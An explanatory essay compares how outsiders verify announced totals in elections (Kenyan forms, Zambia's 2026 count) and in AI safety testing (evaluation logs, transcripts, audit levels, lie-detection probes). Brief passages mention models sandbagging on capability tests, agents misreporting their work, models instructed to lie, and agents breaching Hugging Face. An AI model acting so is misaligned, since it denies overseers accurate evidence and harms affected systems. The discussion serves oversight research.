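# Independent Access to Detailed Records as a Check on Official Claims, in Elections and AI Safety Testing

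## Why a total cannot be checked without the records beneath it

Independent access to detailed records means that people outside an institution can examine the individual records it used to compute a figure it has announced. The idea is familiar in elections and newer in the safety testing of artificial intelligence. An election authority, which runs an election and declares its result, announces a national vote total. A developer, a company that builds and tests advanced AI models, announces how often its model succeeded at a set of test tasks, or how often it did something dangerous. Both figures are aggregates, which are sums or averages over many granular records. Each granular record covers a single unit, such as the count at one polling station or one attempt by a model at one task.

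An outsider who has only the total cannot recalculate it. They can only judge whether it is plausible, for example by comparing a vote total with opinion polls or a test score with the scores of rival models.

### From ballots to a national total

In Kenya, *The Elections (General) Regulations*, as published by Kenya Law, set out the usual sequence in detail. The presiding officer of a polling station closes the vote and writes down how many ballot papers were received, issued, spoilt and left unused. The officer then counts the ballots in front of agents appointed by parties and candidates to watch, calling out each ballot and holding it up long enough for them to see the mark. An agent may dispute a ballot or ask for a recount.

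The officer enters the result on a form (Form 34A in a presidential election) and asks the agents to sign it. An agent who refuses to sign must give reasons, but the refusal does not by itself invalidate the result. Each party, candidate or agent receives a copy of the form, and the officer posts another where the public can read it.

Other countries use similar sheets. The sample in Elections Canada's *Statement of the vote* has lines for each candidate's votes and for valid, rejected, spoiled and unused ballots. ACE Project's *Summary of Process*, part of an online reference work on running elections, adds the number of ballots the station received at opening. A checker can use these lines to see whether the ballots add up to the number received. If they don't, that points to a mistake or fraud.

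A returning officer in each constituency then adds up the station results in the presence of agents and observers, leaving out any station with more valid votes than registered voters. Citizen Digital's *What are Forms 34A, 34B and 34C?* gives the number of constituency forms as 290. At the national tallying centre, according to IEBC, Kenya's election authority, officials check the transmitted images of the station forms against the originals, and the constituency forms against the station forms. They then complete a single national form, and the chairperson declares the result.

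The later forms have no authority of their own. Kenya's Court of Appeal called the polling station's form the "primary document" and the later forms mere tallies, in a ruling quoted in The Standard's *How court verdicts have shaped recent elections*. The Supreme Court of Kenya agreed in *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* that the count at the polling station is final.

### From test runs to a published score

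AI testing has a similar chain. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for what counts as success. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps by running code, searching the web or editing files. *Inspect*, a free software framework for AI testing from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides a test into a dataset of tasks and target answers, a solver that puts each task to the model, and a scorer that judges the output.

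*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run, which is one attempt at one task, as a loop. The model starts with instructions and a set of tools. At each step it produces text, often including its reasoning, and usually calls a tool, whose result feeds into the next step. The loop may last for a handful of calls or for thousands, until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. A scorer, which may be a simple text match, a program or another AI model, then determines whether the run succeeded.

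A transcript is the step-by-step record of a run. The evaluation log holds all the transcripts of a test, along with the settings, scoring and timestamps. The developer averages the scorer's marks and includes the result in the safety report that accompanies a new model.

The rule for averaging also affects the reported score. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks five times each and passes each task four times. Its average success rate is 80%. On the stricter measure that Kirgis and colleagues use, which estimates how often a model would succeed five times out of five, it scores zero. Both figures are correct summaries of the same fifty transcripts.

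Published papers often leave such details out. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) graded twelve papers on how fully they described their testing procedures. The papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for a group of older, non-agent benchmarks. The study was a small pilot, and its conclusion includes doubts about whether the grading scheme is the right one.

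### Five stations, one altered total

Take an election with two candidates and five polling stations, each with 500 valid votes.

| Station | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 240 |
| 2 | 240 | 260 |
| 3 | 230 | 270 |
| 4 | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | 230 | 270 |
| Sum of the five forms | 1,210 | 1,290 |
| Announced total | 1,310 | 1,190 |

Suppose B has won by 80 votes, but the authority announces that A has won by 120. Turnout is still 2,500, and A's announced share of 52.4% is ordinary for a winner, so nobody could tell from the announcement alone that it is wrong. Somebody with the five forms could tell in about a minute by adding up A's votes, which come to 1,210, 100 fewer than the 1,310 announced.

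In a real election, the change at each station could be far smaller. Kenya's electoral commission declared William Ruto the winner in 2022 with 7,176,141 votes to Raila Odinga's 6,942,930, according to the Supreme Court of Kenya in *Odinga & 16 others v Ruto & 10 others* (2022). The gap was 233,211 votes across 46,231 polling stations, or about five votes a station. Moving three votes from Ruto to Odinga at every station would have reversed the outcome without changing the national turnout. The Court upheld the result after a scrutiny that included original station forms. The judges also noted that anyone who alters a station's result has to know its turnout first. Adding votes for one candidate without knowing the turnout could produce a total larger than the number of people who voted.

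### Complete, genuine, and in support of the claim

A checker who obtains the records still has to ask whether they are complete and genuine, and whether they support the claim.

Completeness is the share of the relevant records that the checker has received, and even a high share may not be enough. Suppose the form from station 5 is missing. The other four forms give A 980 votes, so A's announced total of 1,310 would require A to have won 330 of the 500 votes at station 5. That looks odd compared with A's results elsewhere, but it is possible. The same is true whichever form is missing. A checker with 80% of the records can therefore suspect that the total is wrong but cannot prove it.

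The number of polling stations is known before anybody votes, but the number of test runs may not be. According to *Log Files*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for the records its Inspect software keeps, Inspect writes a new log for every test run. When a tester retries an interrupted test, it keeps the old log and creates another. This is good practice, but an outsider who receives one log cannot tell from it how many others exist or whether the developer picked the best of several.

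Suppose the authority hands over all five forms, but the one from station 1, which gives A 360 votes and B 140, is forged. The column still adds up to the announced 1,310, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the forgery. The surest way to detect it is to compare the form with another copy.

The Kenyan court made this kind of comparison in 2022. Two of Odinga's lawyers had filed forms that they said came from party agents at selected stations. These forms differed significantly from the originals, the certified copies and the images on the commission's public portal, all of which matched one another. The Court rejected the lawyers' versions. The test of genuineness therefore applies to records from challengers as well as those from institutions.

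Computer files allow a partial substitute. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes that a release of test records should fail its audit if a listed file is missing, if the number of records is wrong, or if a file's hash differs from the stated one. (A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents; in practice, any change to the file changes the string.) The paper also requires that every published number trace back to a stored record. These checks are sensible and partly cover all three questions. However, a matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash, so a log that the developer altered before then will still pass.

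In an election, checking whether the records support the claim is largely a matter of adding up votes and applying the rules about valid ballots. In AI testing it takes more judgement, because the scorer may have been wrong about individual runs. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, used AI models to judge from the full transcripts whether the marking was right, and then checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had answers inconsistent with the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 agents on the five-out-of-five measure from 20.8% to 40.0%.

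The size of that jump calls for some caution. The two averages imply that the agents passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks, so dropping half the benchmark was bound to nearly double the score. How much weight the new figure deserves depends on whether one accepts the verdict on each of the 25 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that another group had already reported many of the same faults, which lends the verdicts some support. But people need the transcripts to argue about those verdicts, and somebody who knew only the 20.8% would have had no reason to start.

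### Who may see the records

Requests for access vary in scope. The widest is for publication to everyone, which lets anyone download the records and repeat the calculation. The Open Election Data Initiative's *Principle 2* identifies the polling station as the finest level for election results data, and International IDEA's *Open Data in Elections* endorses a set of principles under which such data should also be complete and machine-readable. However, in a survey of 112 countries that McNulty and Mindes of the National Democratic Institute wrote about some years ago, over 40% did not publish separate results for each polling station.

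In AI, Kirgis and colleagues note that some prominent public leaderboards have begun to release logs with their scores. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that benchmarks publish the agent's actions, what it saw on screen, its tools' inputs and outputs, and timestamps. Tests that developers run on their own models are harder to check, and Kirgis and colleagues believe the public has to take those results on trust.

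Access for accredited observers is narrower. Kenya's regulations allow candidates, their agents, and commission-approved observers and journalists into the count, and an officer may limit each candidate or party to one agent. They see the ballots themselves, which later readers of a form cannot do. However, the commission they are watching decides which observers to approve.

An organization can also give an auditor confidential access to records that the public never sees, and the auditor then publishes conclusions about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that leading AI developers need this kind of scrutiny because many details of their safety and security work are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Companies already open their books to financial auditors on similar terms. The paper acknowledges that access now usually depends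 on private contracts, and that developers can influence the scope and timing of a review and what the reviewers publish. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had this kind of access to OpenAI's transcripts over six days on the company's premises. Because the public cannot repeat an auditor's work, it has to rely on the auditor's competence and independence, and on the terms of the contract.

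### Copies and confidentiality

The two fields differ mainly in who holds the records. By the end of a count in Kenya, rival parties have copies of the results form, and a copy is posted on a wall outside the polling station. ACE Project strongly recommends that observers also be able to get an official copy. If an authority later changes a figure, these copies can reveal the change. In Venezuela in 2024, the opposition set about collecting its witnesses' printed tallies when the public could not see results for each voting table, as Caracas Chronicles reported in *Actas*.

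A developer usually holds the only copy of its logs, because it runs the test on computers it controls, with no rival's agent present, and stores the log itself. The Inspect documentation explains how a tester can correct a score while keeping a history of the old values and a note of who made the change and why. It also explains how to open a log, edit its contents and write the file back. A tester may have honest reasons to do this, such as repairing a bug in the scorer, but an outsider who receives the file has nothing to compare it with. This single-copy problem also affects an honest developer, which cannot easily prove that its log is the original.

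Some test designs create a partial second record. *Claw-Eval* (2026) bases its scores on the transcript, logs kept by the services the agent contacted, and a snapshot of the files and other results left at the end. If the agent misreports its work, the logs and snapshot should expose it. They offer less protection against false reports by the developer, which may well control all three sources.

Confidentiality also limits disclosure differently in elections and AI safety testing. Ballots are secret, but a polling station's count normally does not reveal how any one person voted, so the authority can publish it. Very small stations are an exception. A contributor to an open-data forum says in *Entry for election results / United Kingdom* that British officials mix ballots from at least two stations before counting, to protect voters where a candidate receives very few votes. If that is right,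 Britain has no station-level counts to request.

A transcript may contain confidential material. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) keeps passwords, access keys, browser sessions and unredacted request logs out of its public release. Developers may also worry about trade secrets, users' privacy, and test questions leaking into the training data of future models. Kirgis and colleagues think that anonymisation and restricted access for independent evaluators can deal with these concerns. Removing the sensitive parts takes work, though. The UK AI Security Institute's tests produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390. Once a developer has redacted a transcript, outsiders no longer have the record the scorer judged, and they must trust the developer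 that the missing passages would not have changed the score.

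## Choosing the records that can settle the claim

To choose records, a checker can write down exactly what the institution announced, list the ways it could be false, and identify the records that would expose each one. "Candidate A won", "A received 1,310 votes" and "turnout was 80%" are different claims about the same election, and checking them requires different records.

A checker needs the form from every station to confirm A's exact total, but may need fewer to confirm that A won. Suppose the checker has 9,900 of the 10,000 forms, which put A ahead by 80,000 votes, and the 100 missing stations have 60,000 registered voters altogether. Even if all of them had voted for B, A would still have won by 20,000. So the checker can confirm that A won, provided the forms are genuine and the registration figures are right.

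### What to ask for at each polling station

Several organizations have published lists of what an election authority should release. Open Election Data Initiative's *Election Results* covers registered voters, votes for each contestant, spoiled ballots, invalid votes and the number of people who voted. Open Knowledge's *Election Results* (2015), part of an index comparing governments' open data, set a shorter minimum for each polling station. *Election Results Reporting Common Data Format Specification Revision 2* (2020), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, defines a common file format for results. None of the three includes the number of ballots issued or an image of the signed form, and a checker should ask for both.

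| Record for each station | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Registered voters | Spot a station with more votes than voters; limit how many votes a missing station could add |
| Ballots issued | Compare with the ballots counted, to detect extra or missing ones |
| Valid votes | Check that the candidates' votes add up |
| Invalid votes | Account for every ballot in the box; spot stations that rejected unusually many |
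| Votes for each candidate | Recalculate the result |
| Image of the signed form | Detect typing errors and later changes; compare with party agents' copies |
| Stable station code | Match the station across the voter register, the form and the published results |
| Machine-readable file | Run all these checks on every station at once |

Suppose a station has 640 registered voters and its officers issue 512 ballots. They count 260 votes for A, 240 for B and nine invalid ballots, for a total of 509. The other three voters may have spoilt their ballots or walked off with them. If somebody then adds 100 votes for A after the count, the total rises to 609. This is still below the number of registered voters, so comparing it with the register would not reveal the extra votes, but it is 97 more than the number of ballots the officers issued.

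If somebody moves 100 votes from B to A instead, the valid votes still come to 500 and all the totals agree. Only the signed form or another copy of it will reveal the change.

Tunisia applies a similar test at the polling station, which must recount if the number of ballots differs from the number of signatures on the voters' list, according to the Open Election Data Initiative. If an authority won't release the number of ballots issued, the number of people who signed in is a close substitute. NIST has a field for this number, but its definition includes people who turned up and did not cast a ballot.

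The checker also needs the authority's definitions. In *Publishing Open Election Data*, a paper for the Open Data Institute, Dodds (2014) found that countries calculate turnout in different ways. Some count all votes and others only valid ones, and "eligible voters" may mean registered voters or an estimate of the whole electorate. At the station above, turnout is 79.5% if invalid ballots count and 78.1% if they don't. "Spoilt" can also mean either a ballot that never went into the box or one that officials rejected at the count, and a checker who confuses the two may wrongly conclude that ballots are missing.

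Even the term "polling station" can be ambiguous. In Malawi and Zambia a polling station may contain several "streams", and in much of Latin America a voting centre contains several *mesas*, or tables, each with its own count. A request for results by station could therefore produce totals for whole buildings. The Open Election Data Initiative uses "polling station" for the lowest level at which officials count votes, whatever the local name, and anyone requesting results should define the term the same way.

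A stable code matters because names change and clerks spell them differently. Dodds recommends national or international standard identifiers wherever they exist. The NIST format has fields for such codes, and for the number of precincts that have reported and the total, so a checker can measure completeness. It also labels results as partial, certified, corrected or recounted. However, most of its fields are optional, so an authority could publish a valid file with no registration or turnout figures. A request should therefore list the fields needed as well as the standard.

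The file format determines how much work the checker has to do. In *Open Data in Electoral Administration*, Carolan and Wolf (2017) rank PDF documents as the weakest form of open data, Excel spreadsheets as better, and plain formats such as CSV, which any program can read, as better still. In Indonesia, civil society groups had to digitise thousands of published documents before they could analyse them and answer claims of fraud. In 2014, South Africa scanned the results at the stations and offered the figures as a single machine-readable download, so checkers did not have to digitise them.

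Carolan and Wolf also endorse the principle that data should stay online, with a record of each version. If an authority replaces a file without keeping such a record, the old figures survive only in copies that other people happened to save.

### Matching records to AI claims

Claims about AI models are more varied than election results. The table below lists the records that would settle four common claims. The records were chosen based on what each claim asserts, and the table is not an agreed standard like NIST's. In the table, a discarded run is one the developer left out of the reported figure, perhaps because it crashed or somebody restarted the test.

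| Claim | Scores per task | Full transcripts | Reasoning text | Scorer code | Discarded runs | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | Essential | A random sample and any disputed runs | Rarely needed | Essential | Essential | Useful for repeating the test |
| "No dangerous capability found" | Essential | All failed runs | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
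| "The model stayed within its instructions" | Not needed | All runs | Useful | Needed if software looked for violations | Essential | Useful |
| An account of an incident | Not needed | All runs involved | Essential if the account gives a motive | Needed if the test itself is at issue | Essential | Useful for testing explanations |

A checker can recalculate a benchmark's average score from the scores per task, and can use the discarded runs to see whether the developer picked its best attempts. The scorer code shows what counts as success. If somebody doubts that the scorer applied a sensible rule to a particular run, the checker also needs the transcript of that run.

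A claim of "no dangerous capability found" is harder to check, because a model can fail a test for several reasons. It may have been unable to do the task, or it may have refused, run out of time, struggled with a broken tool or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Transcripts help to distinguish these explanations, and the reasoning text may contain signs of sandbagging. But no log can show how the model would have done in a better test, so an outside evaluator has to be able to run one.

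The claim that a model stayed within its instructions covers every run, so a single violation refutes it. Scores are little help because a model can succeed at a task by breaking a rule. The checker needs the instructions and, ideally, every transcript. If they read 300 randomly chosen transcripts, find no violations, and can trust their ability to recognise one, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of runs broke the instructions. That finding is useful but much weaker than the original claim.

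An account of an incident describes what happened and often explains why. Transcripts with timestamps, preferably alongside logs from whoever was affected, can establish the order of events. The cause is harder to establish. If a developer says that an ambiguous instruction caused the behaviour, the natural test is to clarify the instruction and run the model again, which requires access to the model.

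For all four claims, the records must concern the same model and settings as the claim. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and overlooks riskier ones, such as internal versions with wider permissions. They also describe "configuration drift", where a company keeps the same model but changes its behaviour by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. The model version and settings are therefore needed to match records to a claim, as the station code is in an election.

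### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also consider how much confidence a given amount of access can justify. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each adding to the access provided at the level below.

An audit at AAL-1 ("limited assurance") takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. Auditors can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning text, and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous inputs and outputs. They also run their own private tests and make limited attempts to bypass the system's safeguards. They rely largely on the company's written statements and interviews with key staff to learn what happens inside the company.

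An AAL-2 ("moderate assurance") audit takes months at least, and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor gets partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and minutes of its safety decisions. They also get unredacted safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. They can repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described, and use statistical methods to check that the model they audited is the one the public uses.

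At AAL-3 ("high assurance"), the lead auditor stays for several years, with full access to the model's internals and more extensive continuous monitoring, and may investigate anything that worries them. AAL-4 ("very high assurance") is continuous verification designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. The auditors would need to fully understand the company's systems, hardware and governance.

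Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find honest mistakes and confirm that a company has made a serious effort to comply, but they are less likely to detect fraud. AAL-3 begins to address deliberate deception, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out deception on any matter of substance. The paper recommends that all developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems) start with AAL-1, and that the leading companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by about the middle of the year if there was investment in confidentiality protections and common methods. They thought neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible yet.

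The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for checking a reported score, because auditors first get testing logs at AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can report how the model did on new tests but cannot recalculate the developer's figure. Even at AAL-2, the auditor gets only samples of the logs, so the check depends heavily on who picks them.

The levels also grade audits of whole companies, but someone checking a single benchmark score might need every log from one test and nothing about governance. The levels are based on analogies with other industries and on expert judgement, not on measurements of how many errors auditors catch with each kind of access.

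### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much different resources help an auditor. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to simulate the auditor, and then varied the resources it had.

The first resource was model access. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next, it also received the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer, and after that the activity in the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. The researchers revealed these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. The second resource was data, measured by the number of queries to the model, and the third was computing power, measured by the size of the probe. They ran every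 combination 64 times with different random starting points.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers and trained each on 5,000 invented examples. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so that the gaps would vary. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries, and its score was its average error in estimating the gap, which can range from 0 to 1.

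More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs can estimate the gap without access to the internals.

The manipulation task is closer to detecting a falsified record. The developer either reports the model's real response to a query or substitutes its response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe would rate a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score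 of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With only the model's answers, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the number behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped. Detection in this task required access to more than the answers, but it was still difficult with full access. The average score was then only about 0.69, although that average includes the smallest budgets.

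In the third task the probe had to decide whether a language model's reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues used four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The replies came from an existing dataset in which a user asks whether a statement is true. Each model was told to answer some of these questions truthfully and to deceive on others. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly.

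Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers, but only about 0.06 when it did. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The researchers conclude that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another, and the lie-detection results give this some support. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, close to the 0.92 for a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. For Mistral, extra data could fully make up for the missing layers. In the manipulation task, though, no amount of data or computing power made up for seeing only the answers.

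The lie detectors also did badly on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe was trained on to 0.67 on others, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user states a harmful purpose. On one type, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes were learning features specific to one kind of lie.

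The study's design limits what these numbers can show. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data. The simulated auditors had correct answers to learn from, which a real auditor usually lacks. A better method might also do more with the same resources, so the scores are lower bounds. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent all audits, and they name logs, internal documents and the length of the audit among the resources they did not vary. The transcripts in the third task were single questions and replies, which are very different from the log of an agent working for hours. The study therefore supports the narrow point that the most useful resource depends on the claim, but it does not establish how much model access evaluation logs could replace.

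### Asking for less

Asking for everything makes refusal easy, because an institution can reject the harmless parts of the request along with the sensitive ones. Checkers may be tempted to do this when they are unsure what matters.

A request for records is harder to refuse when it is tied to one stated claim. The Open Election Data Initiative says that if the law restricts the detail of election data, for example to protect privacy, the authority should state its reason clearly and use the least restrictive means of protection. This rule is easy to apply to a short list of fields. An authority would have to explain why the number of ballots issued at a particular station is sensitive, and could withhold that figure while releasing the rest. Brundage and colleagues similarly want access for AI audits to be proportional to the audit's scope and the assurance it aims for.

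A checker can keep a request small by asking for fewer fields per unit while still covering every unit. Suppose a developer reports a score of 72% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. A checker could ask for the scorer code and one line for every run that anyone started, with the task, model version, start time, score, whether the run counted, and a hash of the transcript. They could then pick 50 runs at random and ask for those transcripts in full. Because the developer has to supply the hashes before it knows which runs the checker will choose, it cannot alter the chosen transcripts afterwards without detection. The developer would not have to disclose the model's internals or training data, and could remove most of the reasoning text without weakening the check much.

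A small request can miss the records that matter, because a checker may not know which ones those are before seeing any. An institution may also agree to answer only the questions it likes. Goyal and colleagues point out that when outside investigators examined the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they worked through seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust an audit's scope as issues emerge, and a checker should ask for the same freedom at the start.

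If a company won't give a checker access to a model's internals, the checker can ask instead for more queries or more computing power, which may work nearly as well for estimating fairness. For other claims there may be no substitute, and a checker who doesn't get the essential records can only draw a narrower conclusion. With only the score for each task, for example, the checker could confirm that a developer calculated its average correctly, but not that the scorer marked the runs correctly.

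## Asking election authorities for station-level results

A request for station-level results is strongest when it rests on a rule the election authority must obey. Without one, the requester has to rely on weaker grounds and may need to combine several.

### Grounds for a request

The best basis for a request is a law that requires the authority to publish the result forms. For presidential elections, section 39(1C) of Kenya's Elections Act requires the commission to "publish the polling result forms on an online public portal", so a requester there only needs to ask when the forms will appear.

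Other laws require officials to post the results locally. allAfrica quotes an Elections Act, apparently The Gambia's, that requires the presiding officer to report each candidate's votes and the number of valid, invalid and spoilt votes. The commission then displays a signed copy outside the polling centre. This makes the result public, but anyone collecting the full set has to visit every centre before the copies are taken down. In a country with 13,000 polling stations, few organizations can do that.

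An agent's right to a copy of the form, which Kenya's regulations grant, is almost as strong. It takes effect on the night of the count and needs no decision from headquarters. However, the right belongs to parties and candidates, so journalists and observers who get their copies from a party have to consider whether the party has withheld or altered any.

Freedom-of-information law is open to more people but slower. Kenya's Access to Information Act gives a public body up to 21 days to answer a request, while a petition against a presidential result is due within seven days of the declaration. Zambia passed a similar law before its 2026 election. The European Union's election observation mission (EU EOM) welcomed the law in its *Preliminary Statement* (2026) but noted credible reports of requests that met "undue hurdles or institutional silence". A requester should therefore file before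 election day, to leave time to appeal a refusal, and ask for the authority's publication policy in writing.

Observers can also base their request on the terms of their accreditation, the permission that lets them into polling stations and tallying centres. These terms help only if they grant access to the results, and the election authority largely controls their wording. Observers should ask for a clause that lets them photograph posted forms and receive copies of the tallying records. The Christian Churches Monitoring Group (CCMG), a coalition of Zambian faith-based organizations, wants the authorities to protect observers' ability to collect and share results from stations and totalling centres. It accepts that only the electoral commission may announce the official result.

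International standards are the weakest basis for requesting station-level results. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and publishes interpretations of it. Its General Comment 25 calls for "independent scrutiny of the voting and counting process". General Comment 34 asks states to "proactively put in the public domain Government information of public interest" and to give reasons when they refuse a request. Neither mentions polling station results, so the requester has to argue, correctly, that nobody can scrutinise a count from its total alone. The comments are also not binding in themselves, and a national court may give them little weight.

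The Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation (2005) calls for a host country to guarantee observers "unimpeded access" to all stages of the election. Observer organizations adopted it, so it binds a government only if that government has accepted its terms, for example in an agreement with an observation mission. It covers international observers, not the general public.

### Zambia, August 2026

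Zambia voted on 13 August 2026. President Hakainde Hichilema of the United Party for National Development (UPND) had one serious rival, Brian Mundubile. Officials counted the ballots at 13,529 polling stations and sent the results to 226 totalling centres, one for each constituency.

The Electoral Commission of Zambia launched a results website the day before the vote. On election day, the commission confirmed that it would not publish results for individual polling stations, according to an update from EU EOM (2026).

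At noon the next day the commission suspended counting nationwide for six hours. It cited "the security situation and continued threats of violence", as ABC News' *Zambia suspends vote counting in election over reports of violence* (2026) reported, but did not say who had stolen the ballot papers it said were missing. A few hours earlier Mundubile had called for results to be published immediately, station by station, according to MyJoyOnline. He also claimed victory and alleged, without offering evidence, that soldiers had taken over counting in at least one town.

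The EU mission had observers at 64 totalling centres and found that totalling got worse after the suspension. Before it, the figures staff entered in the computer system matched the tally sheet in every centre where observers checked. Afterwards they matched in 81% of observations. Returning officers often stopped for long periods and seemed to be waiting for instructions from headquarters. Many soldiers were present, and fewer party agents and citizen observers stayed to watch. Some of the decline may be because the centres still working by then were more troubled to begin with, since those probably took longest.

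The mission also reported that an armed group attacked the totalling centre at Makeni, in Lusaka, on 15 August and took almost all the station results forms. Witnesses told its observers that UPND supporters raided two of the three centres in Kabwe the following day. If the commission had posted images of the forms online as stations completed them, the theft at Makeni would have mattered much less.

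The commission declared Hichilema the winner shortly before 3 a.m. on 18 August. DW (2026) reported that he had 61.4% of the vote, with five constituencies still to be tallied. The chairperson said those five were unlikely to make a material difference.

The commission cited security as its reason for suspending the count. Neither the EU mission's statements nor CCMG's assessment of the results includes any reason for withholding the station results.

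### What constituency totals could show

Without station results, outsiders worked with constituency totals. The Africa Report, a Paris-based magazine, compared the presidential and parliamentary vote totals in each constituency. Voters could vote in both contests on the same visit, so the two totals should be close, but in several constituencies the presidential total was much higher. The magazine concluded that "hundreds of thousands of votes" credited to Hichilema needed an explanation, according to the Catholic news agency Fides on allAfrica (2026).

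Polity's *Zambia's messy but decisive election* (2026) described the same pattern and improbably high turnout in many UPND strongholds. The analysis, which Michigan State University also published, found a gap of 170,000 votes in 16 particularly suspicious constituencies.

Such gaps can have innocent causes. Some voters use only one of their ballots, and officials may reject more ballots in one contest than in the other. More importantly, the EU mission noted that eight parliamentary seats were uncontested, so those constituencies had no parliamentary vote to compare. Eight constituencies of average size would alone produce a gap of about 170,000 votes, so readers should check that any analysis of the gap excludes them.

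Even a careful comparison cannot show whether the presidential total includes invented votes or the parliamentary total omits real ones. It would miss votes moved from Mundubile to Hichilema, or fake ballots added equally in both contests. It also cannot show which stations were involved, or whether the figures changed at the station or at the totalling centre.

The totals were more useful for judging whether the winner was in doubt. According to allAfrica's *Zambie* (2026), Hichilema officially received 2,965,326 of 4,902,050 valid votes, or 60.5%, and Mundubile 1,856,217. If all 170,000 suspicious votes were fake and had gone to Hichilema, removing them would leave him with 59% and a lead of about 940,000. Bringing him down to 50%, the level at which Zambia holds a run-off, would require removing more than a million of his votes.

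### Evidence from the polling stations

CCMG had better evidence because it had collected its own station results. Its observers went to 1,500 polling stations chosen to represent the whole country and reported the results officials announced there. CCMG (2026) used 1,491 of these reports to estimate the national result. This method is called parallel vote tabulation.

| | CCMG's estimated range | Official figure |
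|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 52.9% to 54.1% | At least 55.8% |
| Hichilema | 54.3% to 57.7% | 60.5% |
| Mundubile | 40.6% to 44.0% | 37.9% |

The official turnout in the table is a minimum because it counts only valid votes as a share of the 8,786,300 registered voters. All three official figures fall outside CCMG's ranges. CCMG's estimates imply about 330,000 fewer valid votes than the commission announced. This roughly agrees with The Africa Report's "hundreds of thousands", although the two calculations use different data.

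CCMG attributed the difference to 30 constituencies where, it concluded, somebody had added votes for the UPND. Turnout in those constituencies rose by an average of 6% from the 2021 election, while it fell by 15% in the other 196. In Lusangazi Central, CCMG estimated turnout at between 36% and 52%, with Mundubile's party far ahead. The official result put turnout at 66.4%, with the UPND ahead. CCMG's local estimates are wide because it had only about seven stations in the average constituency, but the official turnout figure is still well outside its range.

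Observers also received copies of the official totalling record for four constituencies. This record lists the station results that officials used to calculate the constituency total, so CCMG could compare it with its observers' reports from 24 stations. Every figure matched at 13 stations. At one, Mundubile's party had ten more votes in the totalling record than in the observers' report. At the other ten, the UPND's figure differed and was on average 178 votes higher in the totalling record. At Nameto Basic School, for instance, the record showed 113 more votes for the UPND, while every other candidate's figure and the number of rejected ballots were the same.

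Honest copying errors would usually affect several candidates and both parties, so the comparison points to deliberate changes made between the announcement at the station and the totalling record. It doesn't show who made them. The rate of ten in 24 also can't be applied to the rest of the country, because these four constituencies were just the ones for which observers had received the document.

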